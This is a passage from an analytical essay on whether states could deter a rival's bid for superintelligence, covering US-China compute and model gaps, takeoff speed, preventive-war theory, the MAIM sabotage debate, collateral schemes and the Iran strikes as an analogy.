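Cottier and Bye estimate that the Huawei site has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. This compares only two sites, but a country can use many smaller ones. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) compare chip production instead, and estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

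The gap looks smaller when measured by electrical capacity. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States, which puts China at about 43 percent of the US total. Their count includes data centres that do ordinary computing, so it is a weaker measure of AI capacity.

Computing power matters most for a recursion because it limits how many AI researchers a country can run. If two countries had the same model and one had ten times the computing power, it could run about ten times as many copies, so China could not keep up just by stealing the model. However, a state doesn't need ten times as many AI researchers to hide its missile trucks, so a large computing gap is weaker evidence that China would lose its second strike than that it would fall behind in a recursion.

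#### The gap between American and Chinese models

Wildeford and Delaney's six-month estimate is for 2025. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues placed China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that anyone can download. By that assessment, the gap between released models had not become decisive.

Released models may be a poor guide to the real gap. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss data included an internal model further ahead than anything it had released. A company that used its best model only for its own research could increase its lead without outsiders noticing. A small public gap suggests that China could use AI to search its own command networks for flaws almost as well as an American model could, if it had enough chips. It does not show that either country could build weapons as quickly.

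### Small steps before a breakthrough

If progress is gradual, rivals have more time to punish but no obvious moment to do it. Wildeford and Delaney compare this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is a clear signal to retaliate. An AI project, by contrast, might add some chips one month and automate a few more research tasks the next. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous, so a rival that attacked one would look like the aggressor.

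Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell when a project has crossed a line. The company had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR was writing in November with extensive access to private data, and a foreign government would have far less information.

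The state making the threat could not rely on the published evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also propose drawing a line at recursion, where a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors without human help, because this would clearly justify sabotage. The cyber example is only partly reassuring. Although its threshold is vague, everyone would notice a national blackout. A rise in automation from 60 to 70 percent of research tasks produces no such event, and a developer could keep a few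 people involved to say that its research was not fully automated.

A punisher may also have good reasons to ignore every step. Suppose a rival rises in ten steps, and the punisher loses 3 units from each step but would lose 5 by punishing any one of them. If it considers each step separately, it never punishes and ends up losing 30. If punishing the first step would prevent all ten, it should punish. Acting early is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-six chance of preventing all ten steps. A government that doubts its sanctions would stop the rival could reasonably let the first step pass, and then face the same choice again with slightly less power.

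China built islands in the South China Sea this way. From late 2013 it piled sand onto reefs, then built harbours and runways, and later installed missiles. The United States protested and sent warships past the reefs, but no single stage seemed worth a war or serious sanctions, and China kept the bases.

The prospect of a decisive advantage also weakens the earlier argument that small steps are easy to deter. A threatened loss of 11 is enough to deter a step worth only 10 to the leader. But if the step also improves the leader's chance of dominating everyone later, it is worth more than 10, and the threat has to be larger.

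### Long leads in a slow takeoff

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow, meaning that slightly weaker AI will already have changed the world before anyone builds extremely powerful AI. The leader would then face rivals much stronger than today's states.

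Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay that a slow takeoff, one lasting years rather than days, could still give one side a decisive advantage. Such a takeoff would be very fast by historical standards, and when technology changes that quickly, a lead that would once have been trivial can matter a great deal.

The faster economies grow, the larger the gap in output that a given lead in time produces. If two economies grow by 3 percent a year, the one that is 18 months ahead is about 5 percent larger. If both double every year, the same lead makes it 2.8 times as large. If both double every three months, it is 64 times as large.

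The main objection is that the lead might shrink as growth speeds up. If followers copied four times as fast when growth became four times as fast, an 18-month lead would fall to four and a half months, and the leader would still be only 2.8 times as large. Kokotajlo later reviewed the essay and called one of its key arguments flawed. The objection depends on whether imitation speeds up as much as invention does. Followers might keep up in software, because stolen software spreads quickly. Chip factories are much harder to copy, and the computing gap between the United States and China suggests that a lead in hardware can last for years.

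A modest difference in growth rates can also have large effects if it lasts. Suppose the leader and its rival start with economies of equal size, and the leader's grows by 30 percent a year while the rival's grows by 20 percent. After ten years, the leader's economy is 2.2 times as large. That gap alone does not stop the rival from retaliating, as North Korea's survival shows, but the rival may find it steadily harder to protect its weapons. If the necessary countermeasures take 2 percent of the rival's output at first, and their cost grows as fast as the leader's economy, they take 4.5 percent after ten years and about 10 percent after twenty.

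Cheap countermeasures would make it easier for a rival to keep its threat credible, but a rival that doubted it could do so forever would want to act early. In the first year, however, the leader might have done nothing more provocative than grow its economy a little faster and launch a few more satellites.

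## Punishing before the outcome is decided

If a successful bid would put the bidder beyond punishment, rivals have to punish it while the bid is still under way. In the earlier illustrative model, rivals that could punish only failed bids had to threaten a penalty of 1,000 to deter a bidder that was 90 percent sure of winning a prize of 100. A penalty of just over 90 would be enough if the bidder were certain to suffer it before anyone knew the outcome and could not undo it by winning. But punishing early means hurting a state that has not yet harmed anyone, on evidence that may be wrong, and it may start a war.

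### Why a declining state may fight

In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, describes a preventive attack as one that weakens an adversary ahead of an expected conflict, because fighting sooner looks better than fighting later. A preemptive attack aims to strike just before the enemy does, and may be legal, though preventive attacks usually aren't. Writers on AI often call both "preemption".

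In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain would spare both the damage. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot commit itself to restraint. Even if it sincerely promises not to exploit its future strength, nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong. A declining state that sees this may prefer to fight now.

Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 10 a year. They value income a tenth less for each year of delay, so the territory is worth 100 in total. A war would settle ownership for good and cost each side 10. The declining state would win 60 percent of the time, so fighting is worth 50 to it and 30 to the rising state. Both would do better with a permanent split of 55 to 45 in the declining state's favor. But if the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 10 percent next year, it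 will gain nothing by fighting then, and the rising state can take everything. If the declining state waits, it can count on no more than this year's income of 10, so it fights now for an expected 50.

If the declining state's chance of winning will fall only to 58 percent, it does better to wait. All of this year's income plus the option of fighting next year is worth about 53, so the rising state can buy peace one year at a time. In this example, the rising state can no longer buy peace if the declining state's chance will fall by more than about five and a half percentage points in a year. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces this kind of war to large, rapid shifts in power.

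A successful bid for superintelligence could be the largest and fastest power shift of all, although the speed is in dispute. States have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt they would do so over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. These doubts would be weaker if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. An AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

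### The debate over MAIM

MAIM is an attempt to turn the motive for preventive war into a more predictable system of threats against AI projects. Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will happen into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that threatens sabotage.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Chance that this and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|
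| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

The first premise is about what China believes, and Delaney notes that many influential people there doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. On the second, he thinks the strategic case for sabotage is strong but that governments would struggle to begin it unless they were already fighting over Taiwan. The third is plausible partly because China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But American hawks might see backing down as weakness, or think China was bluffing, since many of its "final warnings" have come to little.

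These estimates also imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That is the most dangerous outcome, and it is about two-thirds as likely as the scheme working. The numbers are rough personal judgments, but they illustrate how a state could be quite likely to attack even though its threat is not likely to succeed.

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, expects that sabotage would only delay a determined rival, for several reasons. Developers monitor a model closely while they train it, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good copy. A cyberattack that damaged chips would have to work on many kinds of hardware in many places before anyone switched off the power. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In two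 tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects slowed but kept going, though Abecassis acknowledges that this is a small sample.

Sabotage can greatly reduce the punishment needed to deter a bidder if it stops the project, but may not if it only delays it. Suppose a bid has a 90 percent chance of success, and sabotage has a 42 percent chance of ending it. The bid's chance of success would fall to about 52 percent, and in the illustrative model, the punishment needed to deter the bidder would drop from 1,000 to about 120. If sabotage only postponed success, the required punishment would still be 1,000, unless a rival used the time to catch up.

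Abecassis therefore expects MAIM to fall back on threats of wider punishment, which are more likely to escalate out of control than threats to block a project. He also finds the scheme circular, because its supporters want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A state would sabotage a project because it saw an imminent danger, so it would not need a secure second strike. The sabotage could deter even if nobody knew who was responsible. They think AI projects are easy to damage, since data centres are large and hot, which makes them hard to hide underground, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Protecting all this would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research.

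Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. Small attacks could show a rival how seriously other states took the danger, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. If the rival hardened its data centres and refused all talks, other states would know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They blame the risk of escalation on the race itself, which they say would tempt states to attack each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

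That last point is persuasive, and so is the claim that delay has value. But Abecassis's main objection still stands, because if a rival keeps going, the "next steps" presumably include the wider attacks he warns about. Hendrycks and Khoja also quote Iskander Rehman, Mueller and a third RAND colleague, who point out that a state that halts its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Threats become more persuasive if the state gains something by stopping, such as a matching halt by its rival.

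The leader also could not easily deter sabotage by threatening to sabotage its rival's AI in return. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI if it could damage the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and its rival might not believe the threat.

### Penalties that take effect early or automatically

Punishers could also look for penalties that take effect before a bidder wins, or that take effect automatically. Such penalties are hard to time, because a penalty the bidder has already suffered gives it no further reason to stop. Suppose a bid has to pass four milestones, each of which brings a penalty of 30. A government that values its chance of winning at 90 and looks ahead will stay out, because the penalties total 120. But a government that has already passed three milestones faces only 30 more, so it will continue. Rivals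 can avoid this by promising to return the money, or end the sanctions, if it stops.

Sanctions could begin well before a state reached superintelligence. Abecassis suggests drawing red lines at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily than automated research. After a successful bid, the governments that imposed the sanctions could keep them in place, but the winner might no longer need their goods or might pay them to stop. It could not recover the growth it had already lost. If the alarm was false, the governments could lift the sanctions, and a waiting period like the Glenn Amendment's 30 days would give inspectors time to check. A bigger difficulty is that both leading states already build huge data centres. A red line set early enough to be safe might trigger sanctions on both immediately, and sanctions already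 in force would deter neither state.

Collateral that might back a winner's promises could also back a promise not to bid. A state would leave money or chips in another country and lose them if it crossed a line. After a successful bid, the host would control these assets only while it could resist the winner, so it would do better to hand them to the bidder's rivals beforehand. It could guard against false alarms by freezing the assets first and transferring them only after a review, but the review would have to finish before the bid succeeded. A state planning a bid would also try to bring its assets home, although a sudden withdrawal would warn its rivals. Russia's reserves in the West did not deter it from invading Ukraine, perhaps because it did not expect Western governments to freeze so much.

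Tan's proposal in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies to AI developers. Before deploying AGI, a developer would put capital into a catastrophe bond or an escrow account run by an independent custodian. It would lose the capital if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed, and get it back if deployment proved safe. If the collateral is K and the follower gets no share of the prize, the trigger for deployment in Tan's race becomes

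(I + (1 − π)K) / π

If I is 1 and π is 0.5, as before, states with no collateral at stake deploy once AGI is worth 2. Collateral of 50 raises that threshold to 52, and collateral of 200 raises it to 202. If each state would lose 100 in a disaster, a planner who counted both states' losses would also deploy once AGI was worth 202. Tan therefore concludes that the ideal collateral is twice what one state would lose in a disaster. He concedes that no company or government could post that much against global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help.

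The formula counts the collateral as lost only if the AGI goes wrong, but under Tan's proposed rule, deploying without a certificate is enough to lose it. If the loss were certain, the trigger would be (I + K) / π, and collateral of 100 would have the same effect as 200 does in the current formula.

More importantly, this penalty applies to unsafe AI, not to dominance. A state could obtain a certificate, deploy an AGI that did exactly what it wanted, disarm its rivals and collect its deposit. To deter such a bid, the rule would have to cover any deployment that the rivals had not approved. After a successful bid, the custodian could keep the money only until the winner was able to coerce it, and a custodian in the winner's own country would probably give in first. A false alarm would occur if a certifier wrongly rejected a safe system. The developer could appeal before deploying, but in a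 close race it might rather forfeit the money than lose the time.

A government could also order retaliation in advance and give up the power to cancel it. The person or machine holding the order would then control the punishment after a successful bid for superintelligence, unless the winner had already destroyed or disabled the weapons. Mueller notes that leaders dislike such rigid commitments because they want flexibility, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out threats over the past decade. Existing arrangements for retaliating after a government's destruction depend on signs of a nuclear attack, but a bid for superintelligence might produce nothing as easy to recognise.

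Suppose a monitoring system checks each month whether a rival has crossed a line. It catches 90 percent of real crossings and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the months without one. If the chance of a real crossing is 0.5 percent a month, about seven in ten alarms will be false. That might be tolerable for freezing assets, which a government can return, but it would be a terrible basis for missile strikes. An officer could check each alarm before firing, but then somebody would again have to decide whether to punish, which an automatic order is meant to avoid.

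### The attacks on Iran

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Israel and the United States had by then bombed Iran in one campaign, and they began another five months later.

Israel started the first campaign on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at the centre of Iran's programme, with the possible exception of a new one at Isfahan. On 12 June, Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about the new plant. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first.

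The second campaign began on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Iranian state survived and fired missiles and drones at Israel and several Arab countries. The fighting also endangered nuclear sites elsewhere in the region. According to the IAEA (2026), a drone strike in May damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, forcing the plant to rely on backup diesel generators.

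The attacks did not settle what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium. In June 2026 the IAEA said it had no information about the stockpile, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts the stockpile at 441 kilograms and reports that Iranian officials refused to send uranium abroad, while President Trump said a deal was unnecessary. In a November 2026 paper on nuclear risk, Perry World House judged that efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had not yet succeeded.

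Estimates of how long the first campaign delayed Iran's programme still differ. American officials put the delay at about two years, but a leaked assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. Iranian officials first called the damage superficial and later serious. Nobody outside Iran seems to know the condition of the new Isfahan plant. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel network that the attackers had bombed, though a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown.

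The case supports Abecassis on delay, since Israel and the United States went back to war within nine months. It also weighs against Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that the threat of sabotage will encourage states to open their projects to one another, because carrying out the threat in Iran left the attackers knowing less about what remained. The IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that its inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been attacked, but a year later Iran had still not let them into any of the bombed ones.

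Some of the evidence from Iran supports MAIM. Iran lost industrial facilities that are expensive to rebuild, and it had not tested a nuclear weapon by late 2026. A delay of a few months or years may matter a great deal to a government that fears a bomb. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas both leading AI states do. An AI project might also recover faster than Iran's nuclear programme. Attackers could destroy the project's chips, but it could hide copies of its models much more easily than Iran can hide 441 kilograms of uranium.

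### When a false belief is enough

Much of the debate about AI and nuclear deterrence asks whether the country leading in AI could become safe from retaliation. Mueller thinks that what governments believe about this matters more for predicting a preventive war. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumes that armed forces and economies will need more than a few years after that to absorb it. But a government that expected a rival to become invulnerable next year might attack this year, even if the rival would never have managed it.

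Suppose a government rates the harm of being subjugated at 100 and the harm of a nuclear war at 200. Attacking its rival's data centres would carry a 10 percent risk of nuclear war and would otherwise halve the chance of subjugation. By this calculation, the government should attack if it puts the chance of subjugation above about 36 percent. Because the calculation uses the government's estimate rather than the true chance, a mistaken intelligence report that raised the estimate from 30 to 60 percent would be enough to cause the attack.

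Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence invites a preemptive attack. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that other governments know it. If both assumptions are true, those governments have a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. They might see a limited attack as less dangerous than waiting, since the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war. In a wargame the paper cites, the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

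They think a state could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the main reason to race against them disappears.
- It can hide its progress. This is unlikely, because a project of that size uses a great deal of electricity, equipment and expert labour.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning themselves. This requires a very close race, which leaves no time for safety work.

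Better secrecy may not help. Rivals can keep up if spies can steal the leader's work, but Katzke and Futerman think they may turn to force if spies can't. This argument is strong against anyone confident in both assumptions, but weaker if governments are unsure. Mueller points out that China might prefer to let the United States go first and then put the technology to use faster. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

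The more a weaker state believes that punishment will become impossible once its rival gains a decisive AI advantage, the more reason it has to strike early, and the more dangerous it becomes to the leading state. Publicly boasting that superintelligence will make a country invulnerable could therefore provoke an attack long before the boast came true.

Researchers disagree about how the leader should respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. Resilience would make a preventive attack less likely to work, which might discourage rivals from trying. Hendrycks and Khoja instead want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic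 escalation. Mueller himself observes that a state cannot protect its AI as well as possible and also leave it exposed to reassure others. Spare capacity spread among allies probably alarms a rival less than an underground data centre does. A rival that already fears its chance to act is running out might attack before the underground centre is finished.
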